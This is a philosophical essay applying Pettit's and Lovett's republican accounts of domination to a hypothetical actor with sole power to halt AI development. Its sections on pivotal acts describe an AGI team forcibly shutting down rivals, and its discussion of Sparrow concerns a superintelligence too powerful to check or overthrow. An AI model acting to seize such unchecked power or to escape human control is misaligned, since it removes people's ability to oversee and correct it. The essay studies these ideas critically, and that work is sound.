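# Can Published Rules Make the Sole Power to Halt AI Development Non-Dominating? Pettit's Control Account and Lovett's Procedural Account of Arbitrary Power

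## What is an AI-halting actor, and why might its power be objectionable even if used well?

In contemporary philosophy, republicanism is a theory of political freedom. Its central claim is that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person is kind and leaves them alone. The idea goes back to Rome. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the later twentieth century, and Pettit has done the most to develop it into a detailed theory. The political theorist Frank Lovett belongs to the same school, but in *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012) he argued for a different account of what makes power arbitrary.

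Their disagreement bears on a hypothetical case in which one actor alone can stop AI development anywhere in the world and has published rules for doing so. People who fear an AI catastrophe might welcome such an actor, particularly if its rules were sensible and it followed them. A republican would still ask whether everyone else had acquired a master. Pettit and Lovett built their definitions around slaves, wives, subjects and citizens, so any verdict on such an actor is an inference from those definitions.

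### The case

A halting actor is a state, company or coalition that can halt any AI project anywhere in the world, from a frontier training run at a large company to a small effort at a university. No one else has this power, and no one can stop the actor from using it. This condition, called sole capacity, requires more than superior strength, since even the world's strongest military power has to reckon with retaliation abroad, and usually with courts and voters at home. The halting actor publishes rules that state when it will order a halt. We also assume, for the sake of argument, that it has good intentions.

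No single actor can halt all AI development now, because it is spread across too many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies competing at the American frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models.

A coalition counts as an AI-halting actor only if its members act together as one agent. The world's governments and chip-makers could already stop AI development if they all chose to, yet nobody thinks of them as a single master. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, turned this into a general problem for republicans. Some set of other people could always stop a person from doing a given thing, so if that possibility alone amounted to domination, everyone would be dominated all the time and domination would hardly be worth complaining about. The Stanford Encyclopedia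 of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry describes two replies. Pettit and Christian List require group agency, which takes certain shared beliefs and intentions and the organisation to act on them. A class of students could drive its professor out of the room, but students who have never agreed to do so are only a collection of individuals. Lovett's condition is slightly broader and includes "latent teams" that have already solved their coordination problems or are about to. A standing alliance with a joint command over the halt meets both conditions, though today's governments and firms probably meet neither.

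A company can be "committed" to halting AI in two senses. It may be firmly resolved to do it, or it may be bound by rules about halting that it could not break even if it wished to. These are independent, since a zealous actor might have no rules at all and an actor under strict rules might have little desire to halt anything. Outsiders can use an actor's resolve to predict how it is likely to behave given what it now wants. A binding rule is an external constraint, meaning a check that holds whatever the power-holder comes to want. A published rulebook could be evidence of either kind of commitment. "We will halt a project only if it crosses this line" may describe a real limit on the actor, or it may be a sincere report of present intentions.

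### Pivotal acts and Critch's objection

The idea of a halting actor has a precursor in AI safety, the "pivotal act", which is closely associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines such acts as ones that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, according to the entry, researchers were using the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard", meaning they settle a win or make one much more likely. One of its examples is a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. The entry also compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A Joker that permanently kept any ace from turning up would be hugely significant, though "not necessarily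 good". The halting actor is, roughly, someone who has the power the Joker represents and decides when to use it.

A pivotal act is an event, whereas the halting actor has a standing power that may go unused for decades. This one difference is large for a republican. Arbital's closest example of such a power is a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, which it lists as a borderline case.

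In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, published in April 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized the practice of planning such acts. Critch (2022) considered a team that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and plans to use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, which included wiping competitors' data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running automated media campaigns against them, and threatening any of these. Critch expected such a plan to go badly long before anyone carried it out. The team would have to hire people willing to take an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop cooperating with it. Distrust would spread inside the team as it grew. Rival developers would fear for their property and even their safety, and would race harder and take more risks. If the team did get the technology, it would feel pressure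 to act before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves.

Critch also found a gap in the reasoning behind the plan. Critch more or less accepts that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will eventually build it if other projects continue, but denies that the first successful team must therefore stop the other projects itself. The team could demonstrate its systems to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate. Critch even agrees that humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, but objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

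One commenter on the post replied that people favour pivotal acts mostly because they are pessimistic about persuading anyone else, and that telling them a halt is the United Nations' job does not help if they cannot get the United Nations to care. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether outsiders will listen, and neither side offered much evidence for its forecast.

Most of the harms Critch predicts would occur before anyone has the power to halt AI development. Once one actor alone has that power, it has no race to lose and no competitor to pre-empt, so the objection is weaker against it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's follow-up that June, argued that a process spread over many institutions would be safer than a single lab acting alone. One of its examples was a distributed network of devices that would physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. In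 the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would control the enforcement, and "are we quite sure this world dictatorship stays friendly to its citizens?" That is a fair worry about any enforcer, distributed or not, but republicans have a further objection that would apply even if we were sure the enforcer would stay friendly.

### Interference and domination

Republicans count something as interference only if it is more or less intentional and makes a person's situation of choice worse. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), an article on the power that technology companies already have over people through advertising and social media algorithms, quotes this definition from Pettit's work of 1996. Under this definition, Hamilton notes, taking someone's favourite seat on the Metro without knowing that they wanted it is not interference. Pettit usually pictures an option as a door, which someone can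 lock (removing the option), jam (attaching a penalty to it) or hide (misleading the person about it). A halting actor could do all three to an AI laboratory. It could disable the laboratory's computers, threaten ruinous penalties if a training run went ahead, or trick the staff into thinking that a promising method had failed.

Under the same 1996 definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. By stipulation, the halting actor can interfere in others' choices about building AI. It therefore dominates them to the extent that it can do so with impunity and at will, which is roughly what republicans mean by arbitrary power.

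Two stock examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry show why they care about the capacity. In the first, a well-meaning master has every legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases but for the most part leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, these slaves have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. They are certainly better off, but many people balk at calling them freer. In the second, an imperial power gives a colony's people no political rights but benignly neglects them. The colony then wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the old one did, so on the same view of freedom the colonists have become less free.

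Republicans explain both cases in the same way. The master can whip the slaves whenever he likes and the empire can govern the colony as heavily as it likes, and that power alone makes the slaves and the colonists unfree. In 1769 Joseph Priestley made the same point about the lightly governed American colonies. If the English had the power to take a single penny from the colonists, he argued, the same power would let them take "the last penny they have". Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to the Roman contrast between the free person and the slave, who lacked freedom however much latitude the master allowed. Modern republicans add that domination comes in degrees and that any degree of it takes away some freedom. A halting actor that had never halted anything would have much the same relation to AI developers as Parliament had to colonists from whom it took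 only a penny, unless its rules made a difference.

### Why goodwill and predictability do not help

Pettit has a more exact argument about goodwill. Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, a lecture given in Cambridge, takes a person choosing between two options, A and B, and asks how likely someone else is to interfere with each. Let A be training a large AI model and B be staying small. Thomas Hobbes thought people free so long as nothing hinders them in what they actually want to do. In Pettit's rendering, freedom for Hobbes becomes more probable as this sum falls:

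P(A) × P(interference if A) + P(B) × P(interference if B)

On this view, a laboratory that would certainly be halted if it chose A could make itself free by giving up on A, because P(A) would drop to zero. Berlin thought this absurd, since a prisoner could then become free by ceasing to want to leave. He therefore required every option to be open, including those nobody chooses, so both probabilities of interference must be low.

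Pettit replies that both probabilities could be low just because the doorkeeper likes you. If that were enough, an unfree person could become free by flattering the doorkeeper, but flattery no more makes a person free than learning to love one's cell does. Pettit requires that interference stay improbable even if the doorkeeper turns hostile, a condition known in the literature as the robustness requirement. The probabilities of interference with A and with B must therefore be low for both a friendly doorkeeper and a hostile one, which makes four probabilities instead of two.

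Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the halting actor is friendly with probability 0.99. A harmless project has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down if the actor is friendly and a 90 per cent chance if it is hostile. The overall risk is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0189, or just under 2 per cent, which most laboratories would readily accept. Pettit's test depends on the 90 per cent figure. Choosing kinder leaders for the halting actor would lower the overall risk but would not change that figure. It also does not matter whether the actor wants the position. Pettit observes that one may hold such power "willy nilly", with no wish to have subjects.

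Some critics, among them Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that non-domination is an obscure way of talking about secure non-interference. They might say that if the 2 per cent estimate is reliable, it already includes the possibility that the actor becomes hostile, so there is nothing left to object to. Pettit answers that a low risk of interference can have more than one cause, and that an exceptionally benevolent master is one of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrasing, the republican aim is to make the master "less of a master", not a better person. This answer shows that the two ideas differ, but it does not quite show that the difference matters, and a laboratory director facing a 2 per cent risk might reasonably be unconcerned. The point about flattery is more persuasive. A director whose work depends on the actor's continued goodwill has a reason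 to court it, keep criticism quiet and guess at what will please the actor, even in a year when no project is halted.

Being able to predict the actor helps no more than being able to trust it, because "arbitrary" in this debate does not mean random. A slave who studies a master may learn to read his moods and avoid most punishments. The slave's life improves, but the master can still do everything he could do before. Changing the law to cut the master's authority would add to the slave's freedom in a way that learning to read him does not. The same holds for published halting rules to the extent that they work as a forecast. A laboratory that has read them can plan its purchases of computing power and avoid the projects most likely to provoke a halt, but the range of things the actor could do is as wide as ever. The rules have to narrow that range if they are to answer the republican complaint.

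The complaint has limits. A community might regulate every detail of life under commonly known, non-arbitrary rules, and its members would suffer little domination but have hardly any choice. Most people would not want to live there, so non-interference seems to have some value apart from non-domination. Similarly, a halting actor under perfect constraints might forbid nearly all AI research, and any objection to that would have to rest on something other than domination. Freedom is also one good among several. An unconstrained halting actor might prevent a catastrophe and leave nearly everyone safer. Republicans can admit that and still say that the actor dominates people and that the added safety comes with a loss of freedom.

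### A friendly master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument about AI itself. Much work on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is about how to ensure that such a system would be friendly to human beings. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master. People would be like the pets of kind owners, free to run about only because their owners let them.

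One reply is that a friendly system would interfere with people only in their interests. Sparrow compares this to defending a benevolent dictator. On Sparrow's reading of Pettit, power is compatible with freedom when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful must listen to the people they govern, and those people must be able to check them if unconvinced, in the last resort by overthrowing them. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to check or overthrow it. The reply is harder to answer if the system is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow concedes that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but holds that people would remain unfree so long as the system could harm them if it wanted to. Their freedom would be safe only if the system could not act against them, perhaps because its design made it unable even to want to.

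Sparrow discusses an AI system and the halting actor is a human organisation, but the core of the argument still applies because it depends on what the powerful party could do, not on what kind of thing it is. Sparrow infers that resistance is impossible from the AI's superior intelligence, whereas for the halting actor this is stipulated. The last escape route, a design that rules out hostile wants, is not open to an organisation whose staff and leaders change every few years and bring new wants. The human case looks worse in this respect but better in scope, since a superintelligence might interfere with anything, while the halting actor's defining power reaches only AI. Sparrow also concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. A republican can therefore want AI development stopped and still object to any one actor having the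 sole power to stop it.

Pettit and Lovett can agree up to this point, but they differ on when power is arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their positions, Pettit holds that power stops being arbitrary only when the people subject to it control it, while Lovett holds that it does so to the extent that effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it. The question between them is whether a halting actor that really was bound by its published rules, but answered to none of the people it could halt, would still dominate them.

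## What does Pettit require before a power counts as controlled?

On Pettit's account, such an actor would still dominate people, because those people do not themselves hold it to its rules. Pettit has worded the control requirement in different ways over nearly thirty years, and readers disagree about whether the requirement itself has changed.

### From tracking interests to control

In *Republicanism: A Theory of Freedom and Government* (1997), Pettit held that a state's power is not arbitrary if something forces the state to track its citizens' interests. An openDemocracy article on the danger of oligarchy explains that these are shared interests that citizens can recognise or openly avow, and that a legitimate state uses its coercive power only to pursue them. An interest in clean water would presumably qualify, but a wish to see a rival ruined would not. The article emphasises that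 the state must be forced to pursue these interests, since a state that merely happened to pursue the common good could stop at any time.

Readers can focus on the interests in this formula and ask whether a power serves the right ends, or focus on the forcing and ask who does it. Suppose a panel of incorruptible judges, who answered to nobody, could overrule a government whenever it strayed from the common interest. The judges would force the government to track people's interests, so the government seems to satisfy the 1997 wording taken alone.

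In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) replaces "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" in his account of domination. He argues that a coercive state need not dominate anyone if people share equally in controlling those in power. The panel of judges no longer suffices, because the people control neither the judges nor, through them, the government.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit's move from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" was not a change of view. He came to prefer "uncontrolled" because it is clearer, and he never used "arbitrary" to mean unjust or illegitimate, although some passages from 1997 may have accidentally suggested that he did. Republicans have good reason not to equate arbitrary power with unjust power, since doing so would turn a theory of freedom into a theory of everything good in politics. Dzoba, in the political science conference paper *Guarding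 Against Imperium*, sees a larger change in Pettit's position. According to Dzoba, Pettit introduced the idea of "counter control" in 2008 and 2012 to answer criticisms from liberal theorists, and it clarified how interference could occur without domination but also revealed some disparities in his position.

Pettit's own recollection falls somewhere between these. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes significant clarification and development after 1997, but his several examples do not include the switch from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled". In 2026 he was using "arbitrary" again, to mean "unchecked", and warning readers not to confuse an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. The first phrase means that the power lacks a check, while the second is a judgement on how someone uses it. This looks like the same view in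 different words. Still, only the later wording settles the case of the judges, so a reader who knew only the 1997 formula could fairly have expected a different verdict.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define freedom as the absence of anyone's uncontrolled ability to interfere. However, the definition leaves open who or what must do the controlling, which is why both could accept it. They mention control by the person at risk, by that person's allies and by well-designed laws.

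### Andrea's key

Pettit understands control as influence that gives a direction to what the power-holder does. Simpson (2017) explains this idea in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a critique that mainly argues that a people able to control its state could also dominate any individual. A controls B's power to interfere if B can use it only on terms that A imposes. Protesters would have a lot of influence but no control if their protests always made the halting actor revise its plans, but it sometimes halted more and sometimes less, in no pattern they could aim at.

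In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she asks for it one evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice, because he removes the option of drinking from the cupboard that night. He also goes against what she wants at that moment. But he does not dominate her, because he has to answer to her for what he does with the key and she told him when to refuse.

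The verdict would change if Bob had a different reason. Simpson points out that Bob would dominate Andrea if he made her wait the same 24 hours because she irritates him, or because he has decided that drink is bad for her. A sincere belief that he had no right to keep the key longer would not help, since people act against their beliefs out of weakness or malice. Pettit wants a check that comes from outside the power-holder and that removes the option of interfering, replaces it with one that has worse consequences for the power-holder, or keeps the power-holder from thinking of it. The only inner checks that Pettit accepts are disabling ones, such as a phobia.

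By this standard the example is incomplete, because it leaves out what Andrea could do if Bob kept the key. Presumably she could break the lock, shame him in front of their friends or go to the police. If she could do none of these, she would depend on Bob's honesty, which is the kind of inner restraint that Pettit does not count as control. The instruction controls Bob only because Andrea has some recourse if he ignores it. A halting actor might accept an equally clear instruction from the rest of humanity, but under sole capacity nobody would have any recourse if it ignored the instruction.

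Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, retells the story with a passport. A person who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad gives it to a friend, with instructions to return it only at a week's notice. Pettit then considers how closely a state's relationship to its citizens could match the friend's relationship to the traveller. Unlike the friend, the state is not given its power by anyone. Pettit replies that the division of the world into states is a legacy of history that no agent imposed, so citizens can accept that their state exists and still demand to control how it behaves. Citizens also share the state with many others, so none of them can dictate its terms alone. Pettit thinks they have no complaint about this, because a citizen who wanted more control than the rest would be asking to dominate them. Finally, citizens disagree and will never adopt terms unanimously,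 so Pettit settles for constraints that everyone is ready to accept and that come from a system of influence to which everyone has equal access.

The reply from history does not apply well to a halting actor. Somebody would have to build and maintain the capacity to stop AI development everywhere, so people could object to its existence as well as its use. The actor might plead necessity, as Pettit allows states to do on the ground that none dares to renounce its power for fear that others would take over its people and territory. A halting actor might likewise fear a worse successor. That fear would be a reason to keep the capacity once it existed, but it would not show that nobody had chosen to acquire it.

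### What popular control has to be like

In *On the People's Terms* Pettit asks for popular control that is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious.

Control is individualized if each citizen has an equal share in it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit argues against Rousseau that collective control by the people is not enough. Rousseau wanted the state to obey a general will, which majority votes would reveal under the right conditions, and thought that those who lost a vote should conclude that they had been mistaken about what the general will was. Pettit answers that such a state might not dominate the people collectively but would dominate the individuals who did not share in that will. A halting actor that took orders from the voters of one country, or from a majority of AI companies, would fail the individualization condition with respect to everyone else.

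People's control is unconditioned if it does not depend on the permission of the power they are supposed to control. If citizens had influence only as long as the government allowed it, the government would be "a law to itself", a phrase of Pettit's that Simpson quotes. Pettit's safeguard is that the people are disposed to resist, through votes, protests, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution, and that the government is anxious not to provoke them. The people can have control even when they are not resisting, much as a master still controls a slave whom he leaves alone.

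This condition is the hardest for a halting actor to meet. Even if the actor held worldwide elections to its governing board and obeyed the results for decades, everyone would still be voting only with its permission as long as no one could stop it from ignoring the next election.

Efficacious control is control strong enough to prevent domination. Any workable system leaves the authorities some discretion, so Pettit needs a way to tell how much is too much. He imagines a state run by a small committee. When its members settle which options to consider, how to decide among them and which to choose, they must offer reasons that everyone regards as relevant, such as fairness or efficiency, rather than simply bargain for the people they represent. A member who can appeal only to a constituency's advantage faces ridicule. Even if the committee always follows this rule, so that nobody can object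 to the grounds of its decisions, Pettit says that it dominates everyone, because nothing forces it to decide as it does.

That committee is much like a halting actor with good rules, because it faithfully follows a method that all can accept. Pettit still counts it as a master. His verdict would change if other people had equal access to institutions through which they could make it harder and harder for the committee to decide in any other way. Pettit's examples include competitive elections, barriers to the influence of wealthy or cultural elites, independent audits, challenges in the courts and on the streets, and a constitution that is difficult to amend.

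Rules that constrain the halting actor's staff would not be enough to make its power controlled. Pettit treats the state as an agent in its own right, which can dominate people even when none of its officials does. A judge who would lose office for refusing to impose the prescribed sentence does not interfere at will. The same could be true of every employee of the halting actor, but the organisation could still rewrite the rules that bind them.

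Pettit also denies that taking people out altogether would be enough. He considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He rejects this partly because no robot could keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's ideas of their own interests changed. Advances in AI have made that reason less convincing than it was in 2019. His other reason, which does not depend on what machines can do, is that somebody has to install the robot, and later generations will be subject to the will of those who installed it unless people can question the arrangement and end it. A halting actor that handed its rulebook to software would put later generations of developers in that position.

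### Corralling, discriminatory and discretionary power

A state that can protect its citizens from one another is strong enough to dominate them itself. It cannot avoid interfering with them, because it makes laws, enforces them and punishes people who break them. In the 2026 paper, Pettit describes three powers that would make this interference dominating, and asks how citizens might take each one away.

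Corralling power is the power to force people to live within a state's jurisdiction or to keep them there. Pettit does not blame any particular state for the fact that everyone now has to live under one, but a state can still stop its own citizens from leaving. The people can prevent that by upholding a constitutional ban on it, whether they vote for the ban or leave it in place when they could lift it. Other states may refuse to let emigrants in, and the home state may be able to do little about that. Freedom to leave would not achieve much alone because, as Pettit observed in the 2019 chapter, if every state dominated its members, someone who could move freely could only choose among dominating regimes.

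A state that lets people leave may still be able to treat individuals as it likes, even when their cases are alike. Pettit calls this discriminatory power, and the traditional answer to it is the rule of law. The state must frame its laws in universal terms, keep them fairly stable and see that its agencies interpret them in the same way. People must be able to find out what the laws are, understand them and use them to guide their lives. Discrimination consists in singling people out, and an official who can act only through general, public rules cannot easily affect one person without affecting everyone in the same position.

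According to Pettit, rule-of-law constraints may be effective only where the constitution divides the state's authorities into centres of power that check one another, including at least an independent judiciary. He also distinguishes having these constraints imposed on officials from officials treating them as ideals they ought to live up to. An official who observes the rule of law out of conscience is in the same position as Bob when he returns the key out of kindness.

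A state could lack both of these powers and still choose, as it wished, which uniform laws to impose on everyone. The rule of law does not limit this discretionary power. A 90 per cent tax on all incomes, for example, could be general, stable, public and even-handed. Citizens differ about what the state should do, so they cannot each have the laws they want. Since they all share this predicament, Pettit concludes that they have to constrain the state together, in a way that also protects each of them. They do this partly by selection, when they elect legislators or keep watch over other appointments, and partly by contestation, when individuals and groups challenge the authorities in the courts, in the media or in the streets.

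If another body chose the laws on the people's behalf at its own discretion, it would hold the power that the state had lost, and people would need protection from it. This seems to be why Pettit requires popular control here, even though courts and divided powers do much to guard against discrimination. Pettit draws a similar distinction in the 2024 chapter. The rule of law, checks and balances and entrenched rights disarm the government, in the sense that they make officials less able to resist the people, while selection and contestation arm the people. The people must also be able to amend the whole framework, perhaps by a referendum that requires more than a simple majority, so long as no group can use an amendment to gain power over the rest.

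On Pettit's account, voters need not elect everyone who holds power. He prefers appointment to election for authorities with a specific brief, such as judges, statistical bureaus and the bodies that set interest rates, because elections would tempt them to please their supporters. Their appointment must be transparent, and they must account for what they do. An agency whose only task was to halt dangerous AI projects might well belong on this list, so the control account does not require it to be elected, only to operate within a framework that the people control.

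### The tough-luck test

Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge whether protection is adequate in relations between private persons. People should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, so being timid or defiant does not determine whether someone passes.

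Citizens cannot look a state in the eye, and every state makes decisions that some of them hate, so Pettit uses a different test for political arrangements, the tough-luck test. Suppose that the authorities decide to build a prison in somebody's backyard. The arrangements pass if that person has good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck and need not have come from an ill or indifferent will. Pettit thinks that under adequate popular control, people could regard an unwelcome decision more as they regard a storm, without the resentment they feel at a hostile act.

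In 2026, Pettit adds that a system can pass his test even if hostile officials contributed to the decision, provided that its proper working would have produced the same decision without them. It can also pass if the neighbours are convinced that the decision was an act of spite, as long as they are wrong. They remain free to campaign against the prison. According to the 2019 chapter, an occasional breach does not make a system fail if breaches are isolated and, ideally, people can correct them.

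Passing the test is not enough to show that people have any control over a power. A ruler who settled every question by rolling dice would give the losers good reason to call the result bad luck, but would still dominate them, because the ruler could stop using the dice. Pettit applies the test to systems in which people already share control equally, to judge whether they have enough of it.

### The halting actor's three powers

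Pettit does not discuss a halting actor, so what follows is an inference from the 2026 definitions.

Pettit relies on the right to leave to protect people against a state that fences them in. The actor lets people live where they please, but its jurisdiction is the whole world, so moving would not take them out of its power. Unlike states, the actor cannot attribute the lack of anywhere else to go to history, because its own capacity covers the world. Developers could escape its power by giving up AI, but that would count as becoming free only on Hobbes's view. The actor could also permanently exempt some territory, but it would then lose the power to halt AI development everywhere.

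Published rules work best against discriminatory power. Suppose the rule is that the actor will halt every training run above a stated amount of computing power, whoever runs it. If something really held the actor to this rule, it could not spare an ally or single out a critic, and a small company would have the same standing as a large one. Pettit's condition about divided authorities then becomes pressing. Someone other than the people who order halts would have to decide whether a run had exceeded the limit, and be able to enforce that decision. Sole capacity rules out an outside court with that power. It does not obviously rule out separate organs within the actor that check one another, as the branches of a state do, though Pettit would still want the people, and not only the organs, to uphold the division.

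The power that remains is discretionary. The actor chose the computing threshold in its rule, and could have set it at a tenth of that level or banned a whole line of research for everyone. It could also reintroduce favouritism through its choice of rule, for example by setting the threshold just above what a favoured company needs and just below what its rival is planning. The rule would still be universal in form, and the actor would apply it evenly. In a state, citizens could respond to such a rule by voting out or challenging its makers. People subject to the halting actor can complain, and the actor may listen, but they cannot select its leaders or contest its rules unless it lets them.

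A laboratory director whose project the actor has just halted could apply the tough-luck test to both the rule's application and its content. If the project did cross the published line, she has good reason to think that nobody singled her out when applying the rule. She has less reason to think so about its content, because the actor set that as it wished, under no system of shared control. If the actor wrote the rule years before her laboratory existed, it could not have aimed the rule at her, which is a fair answer to a charge of hostility. But Pettit's test also covers indifference, and the actor has left the rule as it was even though it could have amended it at any time.

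This does not entitle the director to defy the halt. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* holds that people who share control of a power have a special duty to contest its decisions only within the system. The director owes no such duty to an actor that nobody else controls, so she may go outside its appeals procedure and work to replace the whole arrangement. But Pettit thinks people ordinarily ought to obey reasonably fair laws even when the state that made them is illegitimate, because a law's fairness is a reason to comply with it whoever made it. If the halting rule is fair, she probably ought to shut the project down, and the case for doing so is stronger if the danger is real.

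## What does Lovett require before a power counts as constrained by rules?

On Pettit's account, the laboratory director can complain that she and everyone else the actor could halt have no share in controlling it. Lovett does not think this alone shows that the actor dominates them. In his work of 2010 and 2012, he asks whether something reliably holds a power-holder to known rules, regardless of who wrote them or whether anybody voted for them. In that respect his test is easier to pass than Pettit's, but publishing a rulebook is not enough to pass it.

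### The definition of 2010 and 2012

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett holds that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them.

Cotton, in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, explains what "social relationship" and "depend" mean here. Two parties have a social relationship if the best choice for one depends on what the other does or is likely to do. An employee deciding whether to ask for overtime has to consider how the boss will react. Someone buying a newspaper at a busy station doesn't have to consider the seller's reaction, because the price is the same however the customer behaves. A party depends on the relationship if leaving it would mean giving up a great deal, so an employee with a private fortune has a boss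 but does not depend on one. AI laboratories would have a social relationship with the halting actor, because they would plan their projects around what it might do. They would also depend on it, because they could leave only by giving up AI.

Cotton thinks that this part of the definition wrongly excludes some powerful parties. Suppose that a factory dumps waste on a farm, and nothing the farmer could do or offer would make the owner stop. Cotton takes Lovett to mean that two parties have a social relationship only if neither has a strategy that is best for it whatever the other does. The factory owner has such a strategy, so on this reading the two have no social relationship and the owner cannot dominate the farmer. For the same reason, an actor determined to halt every project, whatever anyone did, would not count as dominating anyone. That result would be embarrassing, but it depends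 on Cotton's reading. The looser wording seems to require only that one party's best choice depend on what the other does, and the farmer's best choice surely depends on what the factory does. An actor that decides which projects to halt by looking at what laboratories do falls within the definition on either reading.

Lovett counts power as arbitrary unless it is "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge" to everyone concerned, in a passage of the 2010 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He defended this view in the 2012 article, arguing against Pettit that arbitrariness is procedural rather than substantive.

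An effective constraint affects what the power-holder does. A law that nobody enforces and everybody breaks is still a law, but it is not an effective constraint.

Lovett explains in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism that a reliable constraint must be resilient over a wide range of possible changes in the circumstances. Suppose that for twenty years the halting actor has never stopped a project that its rules allow. The rules may be the reason, or perhaps no permitted project ever threatened anything the actor cared about. To find out, one would have to ask what would happen if the founders retired, if a laboratory they detested were close to a breakthrough, or if a government offered them a fortune for one improper halt. If the actor would break its rules in many such cases, the rules were not constraining it during those twenty years either.

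Lovett does not count self-regulation as a constraint. Like Pettit, he denies that the powerful can even reduce domination by regulating themselves. A master who writes a code of conduct and follows it makes his slaves' lives better, but he still decides whether to keep following it. An actor with the sole power to halt AI development would therefore not reduce its domination by adopting rules that it alone enforced, however detailed and sincere they were.

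Publishing the rules helps meet Lovett's requirement of common knowledge but may not be enough, because everyone concerned must know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on. A rulebook that only specialists could understand would not meet this condition, and neither would one with a secret annex. The condition is sensible because even if a secret limit restricted what the actor could do, laboratories unaware of it would have the same reasons as before to flatter the actor and keep quiet about its mistakes.

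"Rules, procedures, or goals" covers several kinds of constraint. A rule might forbid halts below a stated amount of computing power. A procedure might require a hearing before each halt. A goal might be to prevent mass casualties, normally with limits on the means of pursuing it. Cotton explains why goals matter. If a law forbade slave owners to use certain punishments but left everything else to them, they could still direct their slaves to any end they liked, including a sadistic one. An employer has less latitude, because labour contracts and regulations limit how the firm may treat its staff, and the need for profit limits what it can use them for.

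Constraints can also reduce domination without ending it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A can at first harass B in any way A likes. Their society then introduces a reliably enforced and commonly known rule that A may put B in the stocks but may not whip B. B had no say in the rule and can still be put in the stocks, but A dominates B somewhat less because A no longer has complete discretion over how to treat B.

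### Reasons for defining it this way

Lovett's definition is descriptive, meaning that people can apply it without first agreeing on what is just. Observers with very different ideas of justice could agree on whether a court would reverse an improper halt and whether the actor would obey the court. A descriptive definition can still pick out something bad. Plagiarism, for instance, is presenting someone else's academic work as one's own, and a person can use that definition to identify cases while believing that plagiarism is always wrong.

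Pettit also wants to avoid a moralized definition, but has more trouble doing so. Hardly any individual citizen controls a modern state, so citizens must settle for a fair share of control, and fairness is a moral notion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Other republicans have tied non-arbitrary power to the common good, and Lovett objects that this turns a concern with domination into a concern with what the common good is. His own definition still requires someone to judge how reliably rules must constrain power, but that is more like deciding how strong a bridge has to be than deciding what people owe one another. In a later book on the rule of law, Lovett likewise starts from legal positivism, roughly the view that whether something is law does not depend on whether it is good.

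Keeping popular control out of the definition also lets Lovett argue for democracy on its merits. If power were non-arbitrary only when the people controlled it, "democracy protects people from domination" would be close to true by definition, and would give a sceptic about democracy no reason to change their mind. Lovett accepts that democracy may be the best way to reduce domination, but thinks this needs a substantive argument. However, his approach implies that a privileged group becomes less dominating when it writes down its privileges and submits to their impartial enforcement, which many republicans find hard to accept.

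A further reason is that no system of rules can anticipate every case, so courts and agencies will always have to use their judgement. If all discretion counted as arbitrary, every public official would count as a master. Lovett's example is the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. Congress has given it discretion over monetary policy, and no formula fixes interest rates in advance. Lovett does not think that this makes Americans less free, provided that the bank is answerable to a commonly known understanding of its goals and the means it may use. If its officials raised rates to ruin a personal enemy, they would be violating a public purpose and others could hold them to account, whereas a slave owner who acts out of spite violates no such purpose.

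Pettit also accepts central banks, but because they operate within a framework that the people control. Lovett relies instead on their known goals and permitted means. A halting actor could claim to qualify on Lovett's terms, since preventing an AI catastrophe is a goal and ordering a halt is a means, but the comparison is too favourable to the actor. Congress gave the Federal Reserve its goals and can question its officials about them. If nobody had that role for the halting actor, it is hard to see to whom it would be answerable.

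### List on what it takes for a law to rule

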